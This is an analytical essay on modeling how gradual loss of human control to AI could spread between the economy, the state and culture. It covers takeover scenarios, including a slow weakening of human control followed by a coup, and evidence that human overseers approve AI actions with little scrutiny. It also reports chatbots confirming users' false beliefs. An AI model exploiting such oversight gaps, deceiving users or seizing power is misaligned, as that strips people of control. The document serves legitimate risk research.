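# Modeling how loss of human control to AI could spread between institutions

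## What a model of spreading loss of control has to explain

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture bit by bit, as AI takes over the work and decisions for which all three now need people. It does not require any AI to seize power or even seek it, unlike the abrupt takeover described in much of the literature on AI risk. The standard statement is *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, who presented a conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the machine-learning conference ICML that July. Part of the paper's argument applies to any single institution. The paper also claims that a loss of influence in one domain, meaning a large area of society such as the economy, brings on losses in the others, and this is the claim that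 calls for a model.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that large institutions serve human interests tolerably well, and give two reasons. The first is that people control institutions explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is implicit. An institution that runs on human labor and thought has to keep people fed, trained and more or less willing, whatever its leaders would prefer. A government that wants to clear a square by force needs soldiers who will obey, and a firm that mistreats its engineers has to find new ones. Both kinds of control can be called human leverage, meaning people's ability to change what an institution does, whether through formal power or because the institution needs their work and cooperation.

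AI weakens implicit control directly, since an institution that can use machines to do its work has less reason to bargain with people. Its effect on explicit control is less direct. People can still vote and shop, but they need income to buy things, and the opinions they vote on are formed in a culture increasingly written by machines. In 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing careers, officials find that they do not understand the AI systems behind key services well enough to change them.

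The guide breaks the argument into six claims: (1) economies and governments are roughly aligned with human interests; (2) votes, consumer demand and the reliance on human labor keep them aligned; (3) systems that rely less on people will serve people less well; (4) AI may be given key roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, which makes the misalignment worse; (5) when one system stops serving human interests, others become more likely to do the same; and (6) the outcome could be permanent. A reader can accept the claims about single systems and still doubt that misalignment spreads from one system to another. For example, an economy with hardly any workers might be unpleasant to live in, but voters might still control the government.

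### From wages to the state

In the clearest example, loss of control spreads from the labor market to the government, starting with firms that replace people because their competitors do. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours in a January 2026 interview that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation will come to look irresponsible once machines are better. Duvenaud grants the economists' point that, in principle, someone will always pay some wage for human work. But people are unreliable and a nuisance to employ, and that trouble may outweigh what they add, so wages fall or jobs disappear.

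Income then moves from wages to the profits of the firms that own and run AI, and the tax base moves with it. The government's budget no longer depends on whether citizens are healthy, educated or willing to work. Schools, which once paid for themselves through later taxes, become only a cost. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to grow the economy: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Citizens still have the right to vote, but they now live on state payments, and politics turns into a contest over whose group gets more. Duvenaud expects this to be so unstable that governments will struggle to withstand it unless they disempower their citizens in some way.

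*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes the same chain and, like Kulveit and colleagues, compares the result to rentier states, which live on oil or other resource income and hardly need to tax labor. Its examples are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it describes most of their citizens as living in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend a good deal of oil money on their citizens but give them little say over the government. This is more useful for a model of leverage, because it shows that people can be comfortable without having influence. How far taxation makes governments accountable is an empirical question with its own literature. The paper proposes that legislators tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. Such a tax would keep money flowing to people, but it would also make the treasury rely on AI revenue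 sooner.

Writers on the subject differ about whether a chain like this ends or loops back to its start. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a one-way flowchart in which general-purpose AI displaces human labor and people end up unable to afford what they need to survive. The flowchart leaves out the state and culture. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a loop in which a culture that no longer serves people produces politics that doesn't serve them either. Bad politics then leads to bad economic regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI, which distorts the culture further. The paper's evidence is that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalized political discourse and eroded trust in institutions. Even if that is entirely true, it supports only the step from culture to politics, and the other steps remain conjecture.

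### Whether the domains check one another

Most people who hear this argument for the first time expect the opposite, that people who lose leverage in one domain will regain some by using another. This is called compensation. If workers lose their bargaining power, they can still vote, and the state can redistribute. If the state stops responding to them, the press and public opinion can force it to. Constitutions with checks and balances rest on much the same idea.

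Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, reports hearing such replies repeatedly and accepts that each is reasonable alone, since states can regulate economies and culture can influence states. Kulveit sees a problem when the replies are combined, because the economist relies on the state, the political scientist relies on culture, and whoever studies culture hopes for an economic fix.

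The joint paper gives three reasons why loss of human control in one domain should weaken it in the others instead. First, one domain's influence on another does not depend on human values. Companies can lobby the legislature that regulates them, and the lobbying works the same way whether or not the money behind it serves any human purpose. The channels people now use to restrain one domain through another are therefore open to whoever holds power in either. Second, a remedy that protects people's leverage in one domain often does so by making them depend more on another, as when state payments replace lost wages, and the second domain may itself be weakening. Third, the same incentives act in every domain. A ministry, a newspaper and a factory all face a cheaper and faster substitute for people at about the same time.

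These reasons play different roles in a model. Only the indifference of influence describes spread in the strict sense, where losing control in one domain causes a loss of control in another. The shared incentives would reduce human control in all the domains even if the domains had no effect on one another, so a modeler who sees three simultaneous declines and infers strong links may be looking at a common cause. The shifted burden concerns what happens when somebody intervenes.

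Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In Jedlička's view, they depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people who lose their livelihoods can be expected to notice, organize and fight. People may even resist early, because they act on what they expect, just as depositors who believe that a bank will fail can ruin it even if it is solvent. The objection is a little too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues do raise the possibility that the domains will check each other and argue against it. But their argument is only verbal, and neither it nor Jedlička's critique shows whether resistance would be strong enough. Jedlička acknowledges that the critique's historical analogies are mainly heuristic.

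Tom Davidson, who works on the risk of AI-enabled coups, doubts a different step. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Davidson accepts that wages may vanish but points out that the income then goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Those owners will still be the customers for machine-made culture, and people in high office will stay there. If AI systems do what their users want, Davidson expects power to concentrate in a few hands, and guesses that a world in which everyone loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. One can reply that shares are worth only as much as the state's willingness to enforce ownership, which brings back the question of who influences the state. Still, the objection is a problem for any model that represents humanity's leverage as a single number, because the average would look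 much the same whether a thousand people kept all the leverage or everyone kept a little.

### Nodes, links and feedback

Network models offer a way to state this disagreement precisely. A network consists of nodes, which can fail or weaken, and links, through which one node affects another. In a power grid, the nodes are generators and substations and the links are lines. In a model of society, a node might be a ministry, a bank or a whole domain. A coupling is a link through which a change in human leverage at one node changes human leverage at another. Its strength is the amount of leverage the receiving node loses for each unit the sending node loses. A cascade is a sequence in which each failure or loss causes further ones. Many cascades depend on thresholds, the levels of strain above which a node fails. Feedback occurs when the effects of a change travel around a loop of links and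 return to where the change began. Reinforcing (or positive) feedback enlarges the original change, whether or not that change is welcome, and balancing (or negative) feedback shrinks it.

How much leverage people lose in total depends on the strength of the couplings between the economy and the state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation reduces people's leverage in the economy by 10 points, that each point lost there leads to a loss of half a point in the state, and that each point lost in the state leads to a further loss of 0.4 points in the economy. The state loses 5 points, the economy then loses another 2, the state another 1, and the rounds keep shrinking until the losses settle at 12.5 points in the economy, up from the initial 10, and 6.25 in the state. If each point lost in either one led to the loss of a full point in the other, every round would be as large as the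 one before, and the losses would continue until no leverage remained.

Suppose the first coupling has the opposite sign, so that each point people lose in the economy leads them to vote and gains them half a point in the state. The economic loss then settles at about 8.3 points, less than the initial loss, and people end up about 4.2 points stronger in the state than before. Jedlička's disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is largely about which sign is correct.

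### Why a power cut is an imperfect guide

Much of the theory of cascades was developed around failures that everybody can see. On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds and more than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. An expert panel of ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, traced the collapse to fast rises in voltage and a cascade of disconnecting generators. Protective equipment disconnects a generator when the voltage passes a set limit, which is a threshold, and the disconnections raised the voltage in the remaining grid further, which is reinforcing feedback. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that both countries lost 100% of their load, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, and that restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

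So the failure was quick, nobody could miss it, and engineers reversed it within a day. A loss of human leverage may have none of these features. A power station that has failed delivers no power, but a tax office in which no human decision matters any longer may well collect taxes better than before. In the 80,000 Hours scenario the first firms and politicians to hand decisions to AI do not experience any loss at all. They win, which is why their rivals copy them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a state of affairs in which formal authority persists after effective influence has gone, and *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which calls the spread across economy, politics and culture a cascade, has democratic forms outliving their substance over some thirty years. That timescale is speculation. The separation of form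 from substance is familiar enough, though: Britain's tax authority is still His Majesty's, and His Majesty does not set the rates. (English kings did not lose that power quietly, it should be said. One of them lost his head in the process, which is a point for Jedlička.)

There is also no central place from which to watch control being lost. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), control at the scale of humanity has no defined seat of authority, and people can lose it through an accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational. Humanity's resilience has rested on having many parts that do not all fail in the same way, and nothing alerts people when those parts become more alike. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a gradual weakening of human control, perhaps until machines make up much of the military, followed by a coup or some other fast seizure of power that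 completes the loss. A model therefore has to represent both the gradual weakening and the fast seizure, and one taken unchanged from power grids would leave out the years of weakening.

### What nobody has yet calculated

Kulveit and colleagues describe the spread with a diagram rather than a quantitative model. Six arrows connect the economy, the state and culture, one in each direction between each pair, and an appendix describes the influences they stand for. The only curve in the paper is a stylized one of wages. No equation connects the domains, so the arrows have no strengths or delays, and readers cannot use them to work out whether a given loss would die away, as in the example above, or continue to a complete loss of control.

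Turning the diagram into a model requires finding out which couplings amplify a loss and which dampen it. This would help show where to put a firebreak, meaning a rule, buffer or separation that stops a loss in one domain from reaching another. A firebreak in the wrong place may do harm, because companies' lobbying of the legislature and the legislature's regulation of companies are part of the same relationship. It is also unclear whether models of this type deserve any trust when the nodes are social institutions. Grid engineers can check their equations against a 472-page reconstruction of the Iberian blackout, but no society has yet gone through the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People, unlike generators, can also read the forecast and change what they do.

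## Choosing a measure of human leverage

To assign strengths to the links between the economy, the state and culture, a modeler first needs a measure for each that falls when people lose leverage. An institution's output is unsuitable because it can rise while people come to matter less. Human leverage depends partly on formal power and partly on how much the institution needs people, and most measures researchers have proposed capture only one of these.

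### Counting who can settle a choice

The most exact candidate comes from *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a paper from RAND, an American policy research institute. It starts from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if it can settle a choice whatever everyone else wants. Adding members leaves it decisive, so the informative coalitions are the minimal ones, which lose their power if any member leaves. The same people can form different minimal coalitions for different types of choice, so a modeler has to count them separately for each type. For example, an ordinary US law needs a simple majority in both chambers of Congress, while a constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of both and three-fourths of the state legislatures (*Minimal Stable Voting Rules*, 2025).

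Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. On a board of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the board has ten minimal coalitions. AI systems could then take over seats one at a time, with full voting rights.

| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
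|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first AI member eliminates six of the humans' ten winning coalitions. With two AI members, people still hold most of the seats, but they can carry a motion by themselves only if all three agree, and any one of them can carry a motion with the two AI members. A headcount would fall steadily from five to two and would not show that most of the loss came with the first AI member. However, the coalition count records what members could do and ignores how they vote. An AI member that votes exactly as the shareholders instruct it is carrying out human decisions, but the label "AI" hides whose decisions they are.

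The minimal size stays at three in every row, so it cannot detect what Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the deciding group. It does fall with human disenfranchisement, in which people drop out of the decision. If the board shrinks to three people, any two can settle a vote, and if it shrinks to one, that person decides alone.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This describes a sole director, whether human or machine, but also a jury that must be unanimous, since its only minimal coalition is all twelve jurors. Such a jury doesn't represent a loss of human control. The end state is alarming only if the remaining coalition is small or contains no people, so a modeler has to read the metrics together.

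In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people could not simply reverse a loss of control to AI: the AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people may have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many decision-making structures at once would be costly. Only the first reason concerns coalitions. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) formally studies the related question of when a voting rule survives a vote, held under that same rule, on whether to replace it. If the five-member board also appoints its own members, the last row of the table differs in kind from the others, because three AI members voting together can decide who sits on the board next.

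### When the counts stay the same

AI agenda control, the third pathway in the RAND model, does not change any number in the table. Under agenda control, an AI system has no vote but influences which options reach the people who do. Suppose a board of five people is hiring a chief executive, and an AI system narrows 200 applicants to four. The board still has ten minimal coalitions, each made up of three people, and each coalition can choose any of the four finalists but none of the other 196 applicants.

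The system can control a choice without removing anything. Suppose two board members rank three plans A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. In paired votes, A beats B three to two, B beats C four to one, and C beats A three to two. If the board votes on two plans first and then sets the winner against the third, and members vote for what they prefer, the third plan always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the plan.

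A falling coalition count is therefore evidence of a loss, but a steady count is not evidence of safety. Moon and Boudreaux suggest a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions for high-stakes domains, but this would not help here either. Boudreaux writes down ideas before asking a model anything, a habit that suggests a partial check. An institution could have its officials list the options before they see the AI system's list, then record how many of theirs are missing from it. This would miss any option that the officials have stopped thinking of.

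*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) made an early attempt to measure options instead of voters. In its simulations, an AI system suggests the action it estimates to be most valuable and slightly changes how much the actions are worth. The simulated person can end up with far fewer options. Because this change in value is assumed, the simulations can't show how large the effect would be in the real world. Counting options detects agenda control, but it also rates twenty interchangeable candidates as more choice than two different ones.

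Another gap in coalition counts is that they cover only formal power. If the board's company automated all its work, the ten human coalitions would remain, but the engineers who could once have refused an order would be gone. The ability to withhold work is a second source of leverage, and its natural measure is how long an institution could keep going if its people stopped working. A walkout closes a port within a day and causes a ministry visible problems within a month, but a fully automated warehouse would keep running.

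### Setting goals and reaching them

Another approach is to measure whether people achieve the goals they set. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. People must be able to revise their goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Their lower-level goals must also serve their higher-level ones. The condition about foregone conclusions excludes sunrises, which arrive reliably without anyone controlling them. It also helps distinguish comfort from control, as with citizens of an oil state who live well but have no power. Similarly, a patient whose hospital is excellent because machines happen to run it well has no control over the hospital.

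The definition covers losses of control that coalition counts cannot measure. In one of the paper's examples, people swamp courts with fake evidence generated with AI. All the judges are human and no AI system has gained any authority, yet the courts become worse at establishing what happened. However, the definition doesn't provide a number. What counts as "plausible" or "reliable" depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal, and control is relative to a particular person or group at a particular level. For example, a delivery company may meet its deadlines more reliably than ever while its drivers no longer have any say over their routes.

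*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) supplies formulas for power, which it defines as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals. It combines many individuals' present and future power into an objective for an AI system to pursue. Because the objective accounts for how power is distributed, it partly addresses Davidson's worry that average leverage could look reassuring while a few owners hold all of it. But the paper does not investigate people's ability to influence one another's power, which makes up most of politics.

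All these measures describe the present. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Sienicki and Sienicki, uses separate measures for the present and the future. H is effective human agency at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. Q is the probability of avoiding a permanent loss of agency, given some hazardous process. One can be high while the other is low. A government that hands its powers to an automated system for a month, under a law that ends the arrangement unless parliament renews it, has a low H and perhaps a high Q. A land registry where people still make every decision, but the last people who understand the records retire next year, has a high H and a low Q.

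In a model of spread, each node should carry a value for H. Q depends on what the rest of society is doing, including whether losses elsewhere feed back to the institution, so the model should calculate it rather than take it as an input. A modeler can measure the means of recovery in advance. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they still have the expertise, institutional knowledge and deliberative machinery to restore human decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* gives capacity its own variable, which erodes by an assumed 8% a year.

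### What chatbot conversations reveal

The largest body of data on disempowerment concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. In their terms, people are situationally disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom shows what a user values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of distortion. Severe cases include Claude confirming a user's belief in a government plot and a user handing Claude decisions in many areas of life.

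Anthropic found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300), for distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. Signs that a distortion had occurred were rarer, at 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Sharma and colleagues regard these as minimums, since people who regret following the chatbot's advice may never return to report it.

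The classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the scale has only four levels. A classifier that always answered "mild" would also be within one level unless the human had chosen "severe". The severe rates are therefore less certain than their narrow statistical margins suggest. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend is also uncertain because Sharma and colleagues cannot tell how much the users, the sample or the models had changed. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which counts against using satisfaction to measure leverage.

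For institutions, the definition of disempowerment is a bigger obstacle than the data. Sharma and colleagues do not count losing a skill as disempowering in itself, as when someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That is sensible for a walker, but a navigators' union loses bargaining power when its members' skill is no longer needed. A person can also see the world accurately and act on sincere values, yet have no influence. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible connection between individual and institutional disempowerment, though their data do not test it. Teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone while expressing human values less faithfully, so that important work gradually stops reflecting what people want.

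### Signs that an institution can record

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system handles one task or many. An institution can record these easily, but each can be interpreted in more than one way.

The override rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers catch a system's errors, because it also depends on how often the system is wrong. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct ones that they reject by mistake, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. Suppose two benefits offices both override 3% of recommendations and never reject a correct one. In the first, the system is wrong 3% of the time and the staff catch every error. In the second, it is wrong 20% of the time and the staff catch only 15% of the errors.

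Planting errors can separate the two. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command, and they approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, and users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are able to refuse. But when Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, only 143 of 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check. Neither fact explains why testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

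An override rate also leaves out every decision that nobody reviews. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so in a larger share. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for approval. The override rate can therefore hold steady while people review a shrinking share of decisions. Counting the people "in the loop" is no better because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes, agents that ask for approval turn ordinary users into overseers, so the number of overseers grows with the number of agents.

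*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections do not necessarily mean good oversight and recommends also reviewing individual cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that human intervention can introduce its own risks. Both concern how well oversight works, which is separate from leverage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to the recommendations of a risk-assessment tool and later drifted back. Their ability to drift back shows that they had kept their leverage, whether or not the change was good for defendants.

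Review time is more informative when it is short. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) relays reports that military officers approved the output of AI targeting systems after as little as twenty seconds, which they spent mainly confirming a demographic characteristic. Nobody can examine a system's reasoning in twenty seconds, but allotting an hour doesn't prove that anybody examined it. A caseworker who is allotted an hour per file but must finish thirty files a day cannot spend an hour on each. A lack of complaints can mislead in a similar way. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not object because they do not know the procedure or fear the consequences.

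An institution can test whether it could run without AI by switching the system off for a day. An office may pass only because the offices around it left their systems on, or because it still employs people who learned the work before the system arrived. Failing does not necessarily show a loss of control either. A hospital cannot run without electricity, but the power company does not govern it. Dependence reduces people's leverage when they cannot change the supplier or the terms. The test also doesn't measure whether the institution could run without people, which determines their bargaining power. An automated port might be able to run without AI and also without dockers. The dockers would then have little to bargain with, even if they could take over again immediately.

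### Putting different domains on one scale

A coupling strength compares losses of leverage in two places, which assumes that both losses can be measured in the same unit. But the available measures differ: a company board has coalitions to count, a labor market has wages and strikes, and culture has no vote. Sienicki and Sienicki say that their 0-to-1 range for human agency gives a direction and is not a calibrated scale, and that the parts of their description of a civilization need not share a scale. A value of 0.6 in the economy therefore need not represent the same amount of agency as 0.6 in the state.

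The choice of units affects only some of the model's results. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the coupling from the economy to the state was 0.5 and the one back was 0.4. If a modeler measures the state in points half as large, the first coupling doubles to 1 and the second halves to 0.2. Their product, which determines whether the losses die away, is still 0.2, and the economy still settles at a loss of 12.5 points. But the state's loss becomes 12.5 points instead of 6.25. Modelers therefore cannot tell which domain lost more, or which coupling is stronger, until they justify the units.

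Changing the measure can also change the relative size of successive losses. On the five-member board, each of the first three seats that go to AI removes one human seat, but together they remove six, three and one of the all-human coalitions, in that order. If each lost seat weakened people elsewhere by the same amount, the coupling per lost coalition would be six times as strong at the third seat as at the first. A coupling strength estimated from early losses would then be badly wrong for later ones. After the third seat, the count is zero, so it cannot distinguish a board with two people from a board with none.

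One possible common unit is the probability that, if most of the people an institution affects wanted it to reverse an important decision, they would succeed within a year. This measure can cover votes, strikes and boycotts. A modeler could estimate it separately for owners, employees and the public, so that one group's gain does not hide another's loss. But there is usually no recent case on which to base the estimate, and the one-year limit makes domains harder to compare because markets can change much faster than constitutions.

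## Mapping the links between institutions and estimating their strength

A modeler has to choose which institutions to include and map the links between them before estimating how strong those links are. The estimates are the least reliable part. For example, political scientists have spent decades studying the link between a government's revenue and its accountability, and still disagree about whether it exists outside one region.

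### Choosing the nodes

A model with *n* nodes has *n*(*n* − 1) possible links. A model of the three domains described by Kulveit and colleagues therefore has six links to estimate, and one with 3,000 firms, agencies and newsrooms has almost nine million. Most of these would be zero, but modelers would still have to determine which ones.

A model with one node for each of three domains fits the available data, since statistical offices publish wages and tax receipts for whole countries and political scientists score whole countries for democracy. It is also small enough that a modeler can follow a loss around the loop by hand. But the model treats everything inside a domain as an average. If one owner buys a tenth of a country's newspapers and silences them, the model cannot distinguish this from a small loss at every newspaper. A government also cannot use the model to decide which institution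 to protect.

A modeler can use a network of thousands of institutions to study how failures spread and which institutions matter most, but this requires a record of which institutions depend on which. Bank supervisors collect such records for loans between banks, but nobody records how human leverage at one institution depends on human leverage at another. Procurement contracts, lobbying registers and ownership filings show which institutions deal with each other, but not whether a loss of leverage at one passes to the other. Assuming the same strength for every contact would make the model look detailed without adding information.

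A compromise is to split a domain into separate nodes only where an important link runs inside it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) follows the sociologist Michael Mann in separating economic, ideological, military and political power. Kulveit and colleagues instead count the army and police as part of the state. Their three-node model can't show soldiers refusing a minister's order, because the soldiers and the minister are in the same node. A model of coups therefore needs a separate military node, but a model of tax policy probably doesn't.

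### From an influence to a coupling

An appendix to *Gradual Disempowerment* lists the influences behind the six arrows. Companies buy media outlets and advertising, lobby governments, and donate to campaigns. Governments decide which contracts are enforceable, which speech is legal, and what schools teach. Public opinion affects how people vote, and a stigma against an industry can stop it from hiring good people.

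The coupling from government to the economy is how much control people would lose over the economy if they lost some control over the government. Influence alone doesn't establish a coupling, since governments set property law whether or not citizens control them. Each arrow also combines several channels that may work at different speeds or in opposite directions, so it helps to separate them by what passes along the link.

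| What passes | Direction | Example | Delay | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and taxes | Economy to state | Wages fall, and the treasury needs workers' taxes less | Years | Tolerant while votes still count |
| Law and enforcement | State to economy | Voters lose influence over the legislature, which stops protecting strikes | Months to years | Strict if only a court can enforce the right |
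| Information and belief | Culture to state | Reporters lose their jobs, and voters know less about what officials do | One or two elections | Tolerant while other outlets cover the same officials |
| Staff and skills | Economy to state | Firms stop training accountants, and the tax office can no longer check its software | Years, as staff retire | Strict if the office has no other way to check |

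The delays and dependencies are plausible guesses. Under strict dependency, people's leverage in the receiving institution fails if any one support fails, while under tolerant dependency the other supports can sustain it. All four examples have a positive sign, meaning that a loss in one institution causes a loss in another. The same channels can also have a negative sign, meaning that a loss causes a compensating gain. For example, if AI companies dismiss engineers, a regulator that could never match their salaries may be able to hire them. The link from the economy to the state through staff and skills is then negative.

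Because people act on what they expect, an effect can appear before the change that explains it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers stop investing in skills once they think machines will take over the work. Students might abandon accountancy years before any firm automates it, so the tax office would run short of accountants before accounting jobs disappeared. A statistical test that assumes causes come before their effects would then get the direction of the link between the labor market and the tax office wrong.

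### When one loss calls forth a gain elsewhere

The sign of a link between institutions, meaning whether it spreads a loss of control or counteracts it, matters more than the link's exact strength. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that the sign was often negative in the past. When economic elites captured political institutions, ideological movements and the threat of unrest could restore the balance. When states built up their power to coerce, they still needed people's work and could lose legitimacy. In the authors' view, AI is different because it can reduce citizens' leverage in the economic, ideological, political and military domains at once, which leaves citizens fewer ways to push back.

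A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters whether supports fail together. Suppose a government responds to its people because it needs their taxes, their military service and their votes, and each of these needs has an 80% chance of lasting another twenty years. If the three are independent and any one is enough, the probability that people keep their leverage is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If all three are necessary, it is 0.8³, or about 51%. But if a single cause removes either all three or none, the probability is 80% whether people need one or all three, so having several supports adds no protection.

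The evidence that AI is such a cause is uneven across the four domains. For the economy, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research showing that automation has increasingly displaced labor since the 1980s, and for politics they cite studies of digital surveillance. Their evidence on ideology includes a 900-person experiment in which arguments from OpenAI's GPT-4 were much more persuasive when the model had personal data about its audience. This shows that personalized persuasion works, but it doesn't show that anybody controls what a population believes. They describe autonomous military systems as still largely developmental, which suggests that governments would still need soldiers for some time after they stopped needing most workers. The historical cases are weak evidence for a different reason, which is that compensation succeeded in all of them. They show that the sign can be negative,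 but estimating the average strength would also require a count of the times compensation failed.

The paper also describes how domains affect one another. Money buys political influence, which is an ordinary positive coupling. Political surveillance suppresses organizing that might otherwise check economic power, which weakens an existing negative coupling. A modeler can represent this weakening by making compensation depend on how much leverage people have left. If *L* is the loss in the economy in points and *S* is the share of their leverage over the state that people still have, the gain in the state might be 0.5 × *L* × *S*. After a loss of 10 points, people with all their political leverage would regain 5 points, while people with a fifth of it would regain 1. An estimate from a period when democracy worked well would therefore overstate how much people could recover after losing political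 leverage.

Compensation can also reach a limit when an institution receives more requests than it can handle. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. With AI, each person can file many well-written complaints with little effort, but officials can still read only a limited number. If a million people who have lost their jobs appeal to the same agency, each additional appeal may mostly delay the others.

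Compensating for a problem in one institution sometimes only shifts the burden to another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of state payments that replace wages, and two examples that involve culture. A government that protects its people from harmful machine-made culture gains power over what they may say and see. Giving citizens more direct power over the government exposes it more to whatever is distorting their opinions. In each case a modeler should enter two links, a negative one for the immediate protection and a positive one, with a longer delay, for the new dependence.

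### Oil revenue and accountability

The comparison between AI revenue and oil revenue rests on the claim that people who pay little tax demand little say in government. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested this claim on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. It compared each state's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, with its score five years later on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. It controlled for the state's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and its membership in the OECD, then a group of mainly Western industrial countries.

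States as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings in little money that a government can simply collect. The strength of the coupling in Ross's model also depends on a country's income, so a single number can't describe it. A country of twenty million people with an oil field producing $10 billion a year would lose 0.93 points if income per head was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

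Ross also tried to find out how oil has this effect. When the model included the share of government revenue that comes from personal, corporate and sales taxes, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17%. Including government consumption reduced it by 7%, and including military spending by 6%. The effect of taxes disappeared when Ross measured them two or three years earlier instead of one. Ross regards these tests as suggestive because the data were incomplete. The results are a problem for using oil states to predict what happens when wage tax revenue disappears, because the tax channel applies most directly to that case but accounts for only a small part of oil's estimated effect.

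Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states may differ from other states in lasting ways unrelated to oil. History or geography could make a country both autocratic and reliant on oil. Country fixed effects are a common remedy. They compare each country with its own average, which removes the influence of anything about it that never changes. Ross had tried this, and a footnote reports that the effect of oil was then no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo assembled data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for oil to harm democracy. They examined 53 resource-reliant countries one by one and thought only eight might fit the theory.

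Reverse causation is also a problem. If a dictator ruins a country's factories, oil makes up a larger share of the remaining economy, so bad government makes the country look more dependent on oil. Measuring oil income per person avoids this, but rich democracies invest more in drilling, which biases the comparison the other way.

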